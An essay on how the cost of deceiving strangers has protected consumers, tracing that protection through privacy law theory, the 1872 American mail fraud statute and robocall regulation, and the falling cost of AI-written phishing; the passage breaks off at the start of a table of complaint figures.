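# How the cost of deception has protected consumers, and what happens when it falls

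## How a cost can protect people without anyone intending it

Consumer fraud means taking money from buyers, savers and account holders by deceiving them. Police forces, regulators and courts enforce laws against it, but people are also protected by the time and money it takes to deceive a stranger. Swindlers give up, or never start, if finding and persuading victims costs more than the victims hand over. A cost that keeps a harm rare, though nobody set it up as protection, is a hidden safeguard. Cheap post, cheap telephone calls, email and instant payments each wore away one of these safeguards, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now wearing away others.

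Phishing messages pose as something trustworthy to extract money or information. A generic phishing email uses the same words for everybody, while a spear-phishing email is tailored to one person and may appear to come from a friend or colleague. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported that the most advanced spear phishing required the attacker to pick a worthwhile target, research that person's social and professional circle, and write something plausible within it. If this took an hour per person, targeting a million people would take about 500 working years. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put the cost of generating such an email with a large language model (LLM, an AI system trained to produce text) at $0.002 to $0.004. At that rate, the text of a million emails would cost $2,000 to $4,000, though the attacker would still have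 to deliver them and get hold of the money.

### Fences and closed bags

The theory that best fits this kind of protection comes from privacy law. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, builds on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation that society has four main ways of restraining conduct, all of which raise the cost of that conduct. These are legal penalties, social disapproval, market prices, and physical and technical obstacles, which Surden calls structure.

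Some of these obstacles are deliberate, such as a fence that a landowner puts up to keep people out. Others protect people without anyone intending it. People can't see into a closed bag from across the street with the technology they have. Everyone carries things in bags on that understanding, and no legislature had to ban looking into them from a distance. Surden calls obstacles like the bag "latent structural constraints": by-products of the state of technology that make some conduct too costly to become widespread.

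The effort of searching paper court files protected people in the same way. The files were open to the public, and some contained social security numbers and financial details. To find these, a snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for large physical files, and search through thousands of pages. Anyone could do this once, but it took too much work to do often or to many people. Courts removed that protection when they put searchable documents on public websites, even though no one had repealed any rule.

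Surden takes seriously the comparison between a fall in cost and the repeal of a law. One tradition in legal theory defines a right by other people's duty to refrain from something. If a cost makes other people refrain, the person it shields is in much the same position as someone who holds a right. But a legislature repeals a privacy law deliberately, while a new technology can have the same effect without anyone deciding that it should. As long as something keeps the conduct rare, policymakers have little reason to ask what it is. The absence of a law is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers considered the conduct and chose to allow it.

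Surden's account carries two warnings. Protection of this kind can vanish abruptly. A law deters by degrees, because people can break it a little and risk a small fine, whereas a technical obstacle tends to block the conduct more or less completely until it stops blocking it at all. (The essay also describes the erosion as slow and gradual, which sounds like a contradiction. It need not be one: costs usually slide, and the conduct they held back can still jump once the slide passes a certain point.)

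The other warning is that a cost hinders harmless conduct as well as harmful conduct. Laws do this too. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour stops some people who would drive safely at 67. When a technology removes a cost, it allows good uses as well as bad ones. Surden therefore recommends a rule of "least constraint", which restricts only the conduct known to be undesirable and so counts against simply restoring the old cost.

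Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) describes a case that involved no crime. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting new submissions because so many were machine-written. As far as the editors could tell, many submitters had pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI system and submitted the output. The work of writing a story had kept submissions to a number the editors could read. Once it no longer did, the magazine's emergency replacement shut out everyone, including people who wrote their own stories.

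### What judges made of the idea

American judges had encountered the idea well before 2007. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, to request the FBI's "rap sheet", or summary of criminal history, on a man named Charles Medico. The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in the summary because every event on it was already public somewhere. An appeals court called that interest minimal at best.

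The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary in one place. The government called what Medico stood to lose "practical obscurity". The Court also had good evidence that the obscurity was real, because federal agencies had spent money compiling and indexing these files, which would have been pointless if the information had been freely available. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*, the ruling allows agencies to withhold rap sheets as a category, without weighing each request individually.

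The question arose again in *US v. Jones* (2012), a U.S. Supreme Court case in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's Jeep and followed its movements for 28 days. All nine justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but the majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices in a separate opinion, thought this missed what mattered. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy "were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant surveillance would have required a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense. GPS made such surveillance cheap. Alito thought a legislature might be best placed to set new limits, but Congress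 and most states had not done so, and he concluded that in the meantime tracking for this long went beyond what people could reasonably expect. His opinion does not bind later courts as the majority's does, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with him about long-term tracking, so five of the nine justices held that view.

Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) supplied them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, and explicitly tied his opinion to Surden's theory. By their estimate, covert pursuit with five cars costs $275 an hour, or $184,800 over 28 days. A GPS tracker costs $240 for the same period, or 36 cents an hour, which is about 770 times cheaper. Most of the $240 pays for the agents' time in fitting and removing the tracker. Radio beepers, which the Court had allowed police to use on public roads in the 1980s, cost about $105 an hour because agents still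 have to follow by car. From these figures, Bankston and Soltani drew a rule of thumb that courts should treat a new technique as a search if it cuts the cost of surveillance at least tenfold. They admit that the line is somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a technique meets it.

### The fraudster's arithmetic

For fraud, a tenfold drop is the wrong thing to look for, and a little algebra explains why. Suppose a swindler tries the same scheme on many people. Let *p* be the share of them who pay, *V* the amount each victim pays, and *c* the cost of trying the scheme on one person. Let *q* be the chance of punishment for each person approached, and *F* the size of the penalty in money. The average profit per person approached is

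*pV* − *c* − *qF*

and the scheme pays whenever *p* is larger than

(*c* + *qF*) / *V*.

This is the break-even success rate, the share of targets who must pay if the scheme is to cover its costs. The penalty term comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, which Surden also uses. In Becker's account, the deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection and conviction.

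With takings of $100 per victim, the rates come out as follows.

| Cost per target | Break-even rate, no penalty | Break-even rate, expected penalty of $1 per target |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5% | 6% |
| 5 cents | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| 0.4 cents | 0.004% | 1.004% |

At $5 per target and with no risk of punishment, a scam breaks even if one target in 20 pays. At 5 cents, the break-even rate is one in 2,000, and at the upper price for an AI-written email, counting only the text, it is one in 25,000.

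Now suppose that one person in a thousand would fall for a particular story, so the swindler can expect to take in 10 cents per person approached. The cost of approaching each person could fall tenfold, from $5 to 50 cents, and then to 11 cents, and consumers would notice nothing because the scheme would still lose money. At 9 cents the scheme turns a profit, which grows with every further thousand people the swindler can reach. A gradual fall in cost thus produces the sudden loss of protection that Surden warned about. Real swindlers have different costs and tell different stories, so the change will be less sharp, but whether the cost falls below the expected return still matters more than how far it falls.

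The right-hand column of the table points to a problem for enforcement. An expected penalty of $1 makes up a sixth of the barrier when each attempt costs $5, but about 95% of it when each attempt costs 5 cents. Deterrence then depends almost entirely on the law, which may not be able to provide it. If investigators can bring only a fixed number of cases a year and swindlers approach ten times as many people, *q* falls to a tenth of its previous value and the expected penalty falls from $1 to 10 cents.

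Brundage and colleagues made much the same argument without the algebra, in an early statement that AI would make attacks that depend on human labour cheaper. They observed that attackers had to choose between scale and effectiveness. Generic phishing made money despite very low success rates because it went to so many people, while spear phishing worked better but did not scale. They expected AI to ease this trade-off, so that more people could carry out such attacks, more often, and against targets who had not been worth the effort before.

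The last of these matters most to ordinary consumers. If a tailored message costs $50 in labour and one recipient in ten pays, the scheme must take more than $500 from each victim to make a profit, so people with less than that to lose are safe because targeting them is unprofitable. At 0.4 cents a message, the scheme makes a profit on anything above 4 cents per victim. The 2018 forecast was conditional on adequate defences not appearing in time, and it left open whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run.

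### Six costs inside one formula

The formula combines costs that have fallen at different times and for different reasons. One is the cost of making the falsehood, such as forging a letter, building a fake shop or imitating a voice. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the recent fall in this cost a "cost collapse", since prompts and templates can now do what used to take a video editor or a voice actor. In early 2024, according to Hong Kong police, an employee joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers. The fraudsters had assembled the meeting from publicly available recordings. Ferrara's explanation is that many institutions had treated certain proofs, such as a familiar face on a call, as informative because they were expensive to fake.

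Reaching people is a separate cost, whether in postage, call charges or callers' wages. Tailoring a message, offer or price to one person is another, and it raises *p* as well as *c*. Someone may also have to hold a conversation with the target. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found that this has taken large coerced workforces in romance-baiting, where the scammer builds a false relationship before asking for money. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) points out that even when an LLM does the talking, every exchange costs money. The swindler also has to collect the money and keep it, and faces the risk of punishment, which is the *qF* in the formula.

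The swindler pays to contact every target, but pays for conversation only with those who reply and for collection only when someone hands over money. Suppose that contacting a person costs 5 cents, that one person in a hundred replies, and that each conversation takes $20 of labour. Conversation then costs an average of 20 cents per person contacted, four times as much as the contact itself. Free messages would cut the swindler's expenses by only a fifth, while a machine that could hold the conversations would cut most of the rest. Collection reduces the takings. If a helper moves the money and keeps $30 of every $100, *V* falls from $100 to $70 and the break-even rate rises by more than 40%.

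Brundage and colleagues noticed another deterrent, conscience, which the formula leaves out. Someone who deceives people through an automated system doesn't have to see or hear them, and may feel less for them. If conscience was keeping some people out of fraud, that distance weakens the deterrent, though nobody can put a dollar figure on the effect.

### When a cost counts as a hidden safeguard

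A cost counts as a hidden safeguard only if the harm was unwanted, would have been profitable at a lower cost, and was not already stopped by a rule. Without these conditions, it is easy in hindsight to credit any vanished cost with having protected people. Surden suggests that policymakers ask similar questions about any new technology, starting with which cost it lowers and what unwanted conduct that cost has been holding back, and then asking what else could restrain the conduct while leaving the good uses alone.

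Fraud differs from Surden's closed bag because lying to people for their money was already illegal, while no law mentioned looking into bags from a distance. If the condition about rules meant that no law could prohibit the harm, no fraud could ever pass the test. A more sensible reading is that no rule was stopping the harm in practice.

Whether the harm would have been profitable at a lower cost is harder to establish, because the question is counterfactual. The best evidence is what happened after the cost fell. Without that, a similar harm that cost less can help. For mass spear phishing, the comparison is generic phishing, which is also fraud and was profitable despite very low success rates. The prohibition on fraud therefore cannot be what kept spear phishing rare. Spear phishing also works better on each recipient, so it would have been profitable at the same cost. The difference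 was the skilled labour needed to tailor the messages.

If the cost of a scheme falls well below the point where the scheme should be profitable, and the harm stays rare, then something other than the cost was protecting people. Perhaps it was a rule that worked, or a habit of checking that swindlers could not get around.

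## Cheap post and the American mail fraud law of 1872

Before the 1840s, Americans who wanted to cheat strangers usually had to meet them in person. Victims could then describe the swindler, neighbours could warn each other, and the sheriff could make an arrest as long as the swindler stayed in the county. Reaching new victims elsewhere took days of travel. Swindlers could have used letters to reach distant victims without these risks, but postage was expensive.

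### What it cost to write to 10,000 strangers

Until July 1845, postage depended on distance and the number of sheets. According to the U.S. Postal Service's *Rates for Domestic Letters, 1792-1863*, a "single letter" meant one sheet, and a double letter cost twice as much. Sending one sheet more than 400 miles cost 25 cents. The 1845 Act, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, introduced postage by weight, with a half-ounce letter costing 5 cents for distances under 300 miles and 10 cents beyond that. From July 1851, a prepaid letter could travel up to 3,000 miles for 3 cents.

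The last column below gives the break-even success rate if each victim sends $10 and postage is the swindler's only expense.

| Rate | Per letter | 10,000 letters | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 1845, over 400 miles | 25 cents | $2,500 | 2.5% |
| From July 1845, over 300 miles | 10 cents | $1,000 | 1% |
| From July 1845, under 300 miles | 5 cents | $500 | 0.5% |
| From July 1851, up to 3,000 miles, prepaid | 3 cents | $300 | 0.3% |

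In 1844, then, a swindler writing to distant strangers needed one in 40 to pay, but by late 1851 one in 333 was enough. Printed circulars had their own rate. *Barnabas Bates and the Battle for Cheap Postage* puts it at 2 cents under the 1845 Act, and the Royal Philatelic Society London's *William H Gross United States 1847 Issue* (2013) gives 3 cents for unsealed circulars from July 1847.

The table assumes that the sender paid, but prepayment became compulsory only in April 1855, according to Infoplease's *U.S. Letter Rates Since the Civil War*. Before then, a swindler could have posted 10,000 letters for nothing and left the recipients to pay. But few people would have paid a quarter to read a letter from a stranger, so the old rates protected them whichever side paid. Once senders had to prepay, recipients could open a stranger's letter for free.

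Other changes besides cheaper postage also made mail fraud easier. During the Civil War the Post Office set up its Railway Mail Service and introduced the postal money order, which gave people far from a bank a safe way to send money. The Post Office could now carry both the swindler's pitch and the victim's payment. Swindlers also had lists of names. In an 1866 letter, Joseph Ware, the Post Office's Solicitor, described a New York firm that obtained the names of people in rural districts and sent them circulars for a bogus prize scheme. *Uncovering the Legislative Histories of the Early Mail Fraud Statutes* (Abrams, 2021) shows that Ware's letter explains much about the law that followed.

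Ware thought these frauds were cheap and successful "due solely to facilities afforded by the mail". He argued that advertising in newspapers instead would expose the same men to considerable expense and, in some states, prosecution. His argument comes close to describing a hidden safeguard as it was disappearing. But "solely" overstates the role of the mail. Ware was asking Congress for new powers, and 3-cent letters had been around for 15 years. *The Federal Mail Fraud Statute (Part I)* (Rakoff, 1980) puts more weight on the growth of a national economy, which brought large-scale swindles that local criminal codes could not handle.

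### The green goods circular

The best-known postal swindle offered to sell counterfeit money, which the swindlers called "green goods" and usually did not have. Mixed Race Studies' *Story Of A Criminal* reproduces the testimony of a convicted pickpocket who had worked in the business and described its roles. A "writer" sent out circulars saying that duplicates of genuine banknotes had been printed from the same plates. A "backer" supplied real money to show as the sample. A "steerer" dealt with the people who came in response.

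The writer began by sending out thousands of circulars, each with a false name and a return address. They referred to counterfeit notes as "paper goods" or "green articles". One circular warned readers about unprincipled rivals who would take their money and send nothing. Some replies went from one address to another, often a bar or cigar shop whose owner denied knowing the addressee. Others went to post office boxes that different underlings emptied each day.

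When the swindlers were after small sums, the customer posted $10, $15 or $20 and received a box of waste paper or sawdust, as Representative John Farnsworth told the House in 1870. When they hoped to take more, the customer travelled to the city, met the steerer and inspected the backer's notes, which looked perfect because they were genuine. The customer paid, took away a package and later found green paper inside, perhaps with a real note on top.

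Meeting a victim still took labour, but the circulars let the steerer spend time only on people who had already shown themselves greedy, credulous and willing to break the law. According to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *The Ages of Fraud Part 1*, victims rarely reported the fraud because they feared prosecution themselves. In the break-even formula, cheap post lowered *c*, the cost of each attempt, and the victims' silence lowered *q*, the chance of punishment.

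A few victims did complain. The secretary of a Missouri syndicate formed to deal in green goods opened the package and went to the New York police, who arrested a man. Others who received the circulars had no reason to keep quiet. Anthony Comstock, a postal inspector and anti-vice campaigner, reported more than 1,500 complaints in the 18 months before an 1889 change in the law.

### Making the letter the crime

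Ware's letter described a gap in state law. Prosecutors could charge someone with obtaining money by false pretences, but a broken promise did not count as one, and lottery swindlers mostly made promises. Congress first tried to fix this in 1868, when it banned mailing lottery circulars but set no penalty. According to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *History of the Mail Fraud Statute*, postal workers also hesitated to enforce the ban because an 1836 law set harsh penalties for unlawfully detaining letters.

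Section 301 of the *Postal Code of 1872*, which Congress passed that June, created the offence of mail fraud. Prosecutors had to show that the accused had devised a scheme to defraud, planned to carry it out by corresponding with someone through the post, and posted or collected a letter to do so. They did not have to show that anyone had lost money, so a victim who was too embarrassed to testify was less of an obstacle to prosecution than under the older law.

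The maximum penalty was a $500 fine and 18 months in prison. For a swindler who mailed 10,000 letters and was certain to be convicted, the fine would have added 5 cents a letter, more than doubling his costs. If only one such swindler in ten was convicted, the expected fine was half a cent a letter. Prison was presumably the greater threat, at least to swindlers the inspectors could find.

The statute also required judges to fit the sentence to the degree of abuse of the Post Office. Rakoff suspected that the drafters added this to protect the law from constitutional challenge, since ordinary fraud was a matter for the states. Abrams takes the wording more literally, and Ware's letter supports that reading. When customers complained, the swindlers told them that their money had never arrived or that the prize was already in the post. Hundreds of complaints reached the postmaster at Brooklyn,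 and clerks spent their days answering them. The Post Office was an intermediary that the fraud had to pass through, and it was losing staff time and reputation.

In *Durland v. United States* (1896), the Supreme Court dealt with the gap that Ware had complained about. Durland had sold bonds by promising generous returns, and he argued that the statute covered only lies about existing facts. The Court held that it also covered promises about the future if the person making them intended to defraud. Congress added "promises" to the statute in 1909 and raised the maximum prison term to five years.

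Congress had to amend the law separately in 1889 to cover "green goods" schemes, which offered counterfeit money for sale. Comstock objected to a bill against advertising imitation money because hardly any of the circulars mentioned imitation money. Congress adopted his preferred text, which listed the slang the circulars used, including "green cigars". It also covered both real and pretended sales of counterfeit notes. Abrams points out that otherwise a defendant accused of selling counterfeits could have argued that he was only pretending to sell them in order to swindle buyers.

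### The fraud order

A criminal case required a defendant, and Ware had warned that most of the addresses were fictitious. Section 300 of the 1872 code also let the Postmaster General act without a prosecution, on "evidence satisfactory to him". He could forbid postmasters to pay money orders to a named person or firm, and could have registered letters addressed to that person or firm sent back to the writers with the word "fraudulent" on the outside, though officials still could not open the letters.

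This was the fraud order, and its great advantage was speed. Replies to a mailing came in over days or weeks, so an order issued in time could return money to people who had already posted it, whereas a conviction months later might deter the next swindle. Later regulators tried the same approach by having telephone carriers and card processors cut off service.

The Postmaster General soon used this power against established businesses as well as anonymous crooks. Balleisen gives the example of Richard Sears, whose mail-order company became Sears, Roebuck, in *The Enduring Dilemmas of Antifraud Regulation*, the opening chapter of *Fraud: An American History from Barnum to Madoff* (2017). By 1894 Sears had more than 100 employees and endorsements from leading banks, and was struggling to keep up with demand. On December 11, two weeks before Christmas, the Postmaster General issued a fraud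 order against the firm. By then, according to Balleisen, such an order stopped mail both to and from a firm. He considers it a greater commercial danger than a civil suit or even a criminal prosecution, because it publicly branded the firm a fraud while cutting off its trade. Sears got the order removed and went on to enormous success.

An order worked best against a business that relied on its established name, but a green goods writer could invent another name by the next morning. To deal with this, the 1889 law made it an offence to use a false name or address for a fraudulent scheme conducted by post, but enforcing it again meant finding the person behind the scheme.

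The Supreme Court set one limit on the power in *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902). The Postmaster General had stopped the mail of a school that taught that the mind could cure disease. The Court ruled that the value of such treatment was a matter of opinion, which the fraud order law did not cover, and that judges could intervene when an official went beyond the statute. Two years later, in *Public Clearing House v. Coyne*, the Court upheld the fraud order system itself. The business in that case ran a membership scheme whose payouts depended on recruiting more members. The Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process did not entitle the business to a trial before the Post Office acted.

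So a firm could still go to court, but only after its mail had stopped. In *People's United States Bank*, a St. Louis bank alleged that an official had told it to answer the charges or have them taken as true, and had refused to show it the inspectors' reports. No witness testified under oath. The bank had some hearing, since it sent a written reply with affidavits, but it could not test the evidence. The U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri (1907) thought it "very doubtful" that the Postmaster General's findings could bind a court if there had been no hearing.

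The objection is strong. A mail-order firm that loses its Christmas orders does not get them back by winning its case in February, and the official who made the accusation also decided whether it was true. But requiring a full trial before every fraud order would have removed most of the orders' usefulness. A short suspension followed by a prompt hearing seems better, with the firm's incoming money held until someone independent has ruled. Balleisen finds that complaints from businesses often led to more formal procedure, and that this slowed enforcement.

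Today's successors to the fraud order are rarely used. OrboGraph's *USPS OIG Spring 2026 Report* lists three complaints, three cease-and-desist orders and no orders withholding mail in the six months to March 2026. Slow procedure may be one reason, and another may be that swindlers now have cheaper ways to reach people than the post.

### Whether fraud fell

Mail fraud certainly didn't fall quickly after the 1872 law. Farnsworth's sawdust boxes of 1870 were still the subject of Comstock's complaints 17 years after the statute passed. The number of complaints can't show whether the swindle had grown or shrunk, because a famous campaigner attracts complaints, but it had clearly continued. Abrams thinks that later enforcement "probably" reduced the number of sawdust swindlers. Counts of prosecutions or fraud orders wouldn't show whether it did, because they rise both when inspectors work harder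 and when there is more fraud to find.

The case for success is stronger for lottery fraud, though Abrams credits a different section of the 1872 code. That section made it a crime to mail material about illegal lotteries, and in 1876 Congress deleted the word "illegal". Prosecutors then had to prove only that the defendant had mailed lottery material, not that he intended to cheat anyone. This was much easier to prove, but the rule also shut honest lotteries out of the post, which made the most effective rule the clumsiest by Surden's test of least constraint.

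Balleisen credits regulation with limiting the scale of business fraud, but that claim is about the New Deal and the decades after the Second World War. The book also largely leaves out classic confidence tricks. *Fraud* (2017), a review in The American Interest, observes that the book is mainly about the fight against fraud rather than how much fraud there was.

When Congress revised the law in 1909, it dropped the requirement that a scheme depend on opening a correspondence by post. A court had earlier thrown out a case in which the first contact was a newspaper advertisement. Abrams believes that large frauds were increasingly starting that way. Ware had predicted in 1866 that newspapers would cost swindlers more, so the shift could mean that the law had driven them to a more expensive method. It could also mean that newspapers had become a cheap way to reach a mass audience and that swindlers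 chose them for that reason.

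## Cheap telephone calls, from sales rooms to robocalls

A green goods circular could reach thousands of strangers, but a salesperson on the telephone could answer their doubts. Swindlers who sold worthless investments or prizes by telephone filled rented rooms with salespeople, and their main costs were long-distance calls and wages.

Congress stated in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 that more than 300,000 telephone salespeople were calling more than 18 million Americans every day, or about 60 people each. At the federal minimum wage at the time, $4.25 an hour, an eight-hour shift cost $34, or 57 cents per person called. Most of these salespeople worked for lawful businesses, but fraudulent sales rooms had to pay callers too.

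The price of calls fell first, as rival carriers competed for long-distance traffic after the break-up of the AT&T telephone monopoly in 1984. Internet calling then made calls almost free, and automatic diallers could place them and play a recording with nobody on the swindler's end. A robocall is a call dialled by machine that plays a recorded or synthetic voice.

The table compares the three stages, assuming the caller takes $100 from each victim. The line prices and call lengths (three minutes for a salesperson, 30 seconds for a recording) are round numbers for illustration.

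| Stage | Line | Wages | Cost per call | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales room, 40 cents a minute | $1.20 | 57 cents | $1.77 | about 1 in 56 |
| Sales room, 10 cents a minute | 30 cents | 57 cents | 87 cents | about 1 in 115 |
| Robocall, 1 cent a minute | 0.5 cents | none | 0.5 cents | 1 in 20,000 |

In this example, cheaper lines halve the cost of a call, which could make a marginal sales room profitable. But wages then make up two-thirds of the remaining cost, and further cuts in telephone rates can't reduce them. A robocall doesn't require a paid caller, and it costs less than a hundredth as much as a call from the sales room.

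Swindlers still need people to talk to their targets. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes scams, such as fake technical support, that send out automated lures in bulk and use on-call scammers only for those who respond. If one person in 1,000 responds and each conversation costs $2 in wages, that adds a fifth of a cent to the average cost of a call.

Recent losses suggest that wages once made much of this fraud unprofitable. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reports that Americans received more than 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025 and lost $2 billion. That is just under 7 cents per call or text. A swindler can profit at that rate when a call costs half a cent, but not when it costs 57 cents in wages. The comparison is rough, because many victims never report their losses and a live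 salesperson would persuade more people than a recording. Still, losses would have to be more than eight times as high to cover the wages alone.

Internet calling also let callers choose the number that appeared on the recipient's screen, a practice known as spoofing. Some uses are harmless. A doctor calling from a personal phone may want to show the office number, and a domestic violence shelter may need to hide its own. But swindlers use it to show a local number, or the number of a bank or government agency, so that more people answer and believe them. In the break-even formula, spoofing raises *p*, the share of people who pay, and lowers *q*, the chance of punishment, because victims can report only a false number.

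### Putting the salesperson back by law

The 1991 Act made callers get consent before using automatic diallers or recorded voices for many kinds of call. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), the rules are strictest for mobile phones, where nearly all automated calls need consent except in an emergency. On home landlines, recorded advertising needs written consent, but other recorded messages do not. A seller without consent could still telephone people but had to pay someone to make the calls, so the Act in effect restored the labour cost that automation had removed.

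It also gave people who receive illegal calls a reason to enforce the law themselves. They can sue for $500 per call, and a court can raise that to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. If one illegal call in 1,000 led to a $500 award that the caller paid, the expected penalty would be 50 cents a call, close to the old cost in wages. If only one in 100,000 did, it would be half a cent. The size of the award therefore matters much less than whether anyone can find the caller and make them pay.

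The Telemarketing Sales Rule of 1995 dealt more directly with crooked sales rooms. In 1994 Congress found that telephone sellers moved easily from state to state and that consumers and others were losing an estimated $40 billion a year to telemarketing fraud. It ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, to write the rule. Salespeople had to say promptly who they were selling for and that the call was a sales call, and they could not call homes before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. The rule also made anyone who knowingly gave a deceptive seller substantial help liable.

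Cheap calls had let swindlers work far from anyone likely to prosecute them, and the rule tried to restore the legal risk they had faced when their victims lived nearby. State attorneys general could sue in federal court, so swindlers gained less by moving the sales room across a state line. In 2024 the FTC extended the rule to protect businesses that receive illegal sales calls.

### Why the Do Not Call Registry worked on honest sellers

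Since 2003, Americans have been able to add their numbers to the National Do Not Call Registry. Sellers must remove newly registered numbers from their lists at least every 31 days. By September 2025, the registry held 258.5 million numbers, according to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025).

The registry is a list and does not block calls, so it works only if callers check it. Lawful sellers have good reasons to do so. They have a name, a bank account and often a shop, so the government can find them and collect a penalty. They also lose little by complying, because somebody who has asked not to get sales calls is a poor prospect.

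The list also costs little. Sellers can download the first five area codes free (FTC, 2026). From October 2026, each further area code costs $85 a year and the whole country costs $23,425 (Rijo, 2026, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*). The national price is less than a hundredth of a cent per number.

None of this gives a criminal a reason to check the list. Someone selling a fake debt relief scheme is already committing fraud and relying on not being found, so one more offence does little to deter them. The registry added a penalty to the right-hand side of the formula, but it affected only callers who had a meaningful chance of being punished.

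The complaint figures fit this explanation but can't prove it. In the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, the FTC received 802,144 complaints about live callers, or about three for every 1,000 registered numbers. It received twice as many about robocalls. Most sales robocalls are illegal whether or not the number is on the registry. Many people never complain about either kind of call, and the data don't include the sales calls that the registry prevented.

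The registry may also have helped consumers by giving them an easy rule, which is to hang up on unexpected sales calls. With most honest sellers gone, such a call is more likely to be a fraud, though the rule only helps people who know this.

### How one carrier signs a number and another checks it

The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 prohibits spoofing, or displaying a false number, with intent to defraud or cause harm. It had the same weakness as the registry, because the people most likely to spoof for profit were already committing fraud. The TRACED Act of 2019 raised penalties and also made telephone companies change their networks, mainly by adopting STIR/SHAKEN, a system that attaches a digital signature to a call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, required large carriers to use it on their internet-based networks by June 2021 and extended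 the requirement to most others by the end of 2023.

A signed call goes through these steps:

1. The caller's carrier checks what it knows about the customer and about the customer's right to use the number.
2. It chooses a level of "attestation". Full attestation means the carrier has verified both the customer and the number. Partial attestation means it knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number. Gateway attestation covers calls it cannot verify, such as those arriving from a foreign network.
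3. It puts the calling number, the number dialled, the time and the attestation level into a short digital record. It signs this with a secret key that only it holds, and sends the record with the call.
4. The recipient's carrier obtains the matching public key from the first carrier's certificate and checks the signature. If somebody has altered the number along the way, the check fails.
5. The recipient's carrier uses the result, along with other evidence such as calling patterns, to decide whether to put the call through, label it "spam likely" or block it.

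Call signing makes it harder to call from somebody else's number, but a swindler can still rent a number, pass the carrier's checks and lie to everyone who answers. The carrier signs the call before anybody speaks, so the signature doesn't cover what the caller says.

The system also depends on the first carrier attesting calls accurately. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a local Democratic Party figure who was not involved. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, had given them full attestation. A false number with a valid signature is arguably worse than one with no signature, because other carriers have more reason to let the call through.

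Many calls never carry a full signature. The Congressional Research Service found that large carriers had implemented the system almost completely by early 2026, but only about 45% of all call traffic was fully signed. Older telephone equipment cannot use the system, and replacing it is expensive for small companies. The consumer group PIRG counts companies instead of calls, and its figures are more worrying because a swindler needs only one willing or careless company. PIRG found that 17% of providers had fully implemented the system in 2021, as Public News Service (2021) reported. By September 2025 the share was 44%, down from 47% the year before, according to CBS News.

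### Fines, and then the carriers

Signatures help investigators even when they do not stop a call. An industry group traces suspicious calls by asking the recipient's carrier which company handed it the call, then asking that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the origin. Each company has 24 hours to respond. A signed record can shorten the search considerably.

The FCC rarely collects the fines it imposes on robocallers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had ordered $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and had collected $6,790. The FCC cannot sue to collect its fines, so it has to refer them to the Department of Justice, which often cannot find the callers or has more pressing cases. The Congressional Research Service counted nine referrals between January 2018 and November 2023, of which the department actively pursued two. Neither agency collected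 any of the penalties imposed in 2023.

There was some improvement in 2024, when the Department of Justice won a $9.9 million penalty against an Idaho man over thousands of spoofed calls. That year it also reached a $10 million settlement with a company that had helped to place billions of illegal robocalls. The penalty was at most half a cent a call, roughly what the call cost in the table above, and the settlement suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it. Citizens Disability, which the FTC accused of making tens of millions of illegal calls, agreed to pay $1 million. That is no more than 5 cents a call, far below $500.

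Regulators have more power over the carriers, because every call has to pass through one. Since 2021 voice providers have had to describe their defences against robocalls in an FCC database. If the FCC removes a provider from it, other companies must refuse that provider's calls. Like the Postmaster General's fraud order, removal cuts off service without a conviction, but the FCC has given companies more warning. In December 2024 it told 2,411 providers to correct their entries or explain why they should stay in the database. In August 2025 it removed 185 providers that had turned up in traced calls, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others.

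I expect this to work better than fining callers, since a carrier has a business to lose. But carriers also earn money from the calls they carry. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies* (2026) says that some companies let scammers through because ignoring them is profitable. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on what a carrier should find out about new customers before letting them make calls. One bill in Congress would go further and make voice providers post a bond before they could do business. Putting a price on entry is close to restoring the cost that cheap calls removed, though small honest providers would have to pay it too.

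In the latest measure, the FCC voted in November 2026 to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining American phone numbers directly (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The decision was partly about espionage, and it is too early to know how it will affect robocalls.

### Complaints fell, but the calls kept coming

The FTC's complaint figures look encouraging until 2025.

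| Fiscal year | Robocall complaints | Live-caller complaints | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.43 million | 1.10 million | 5.01 million |
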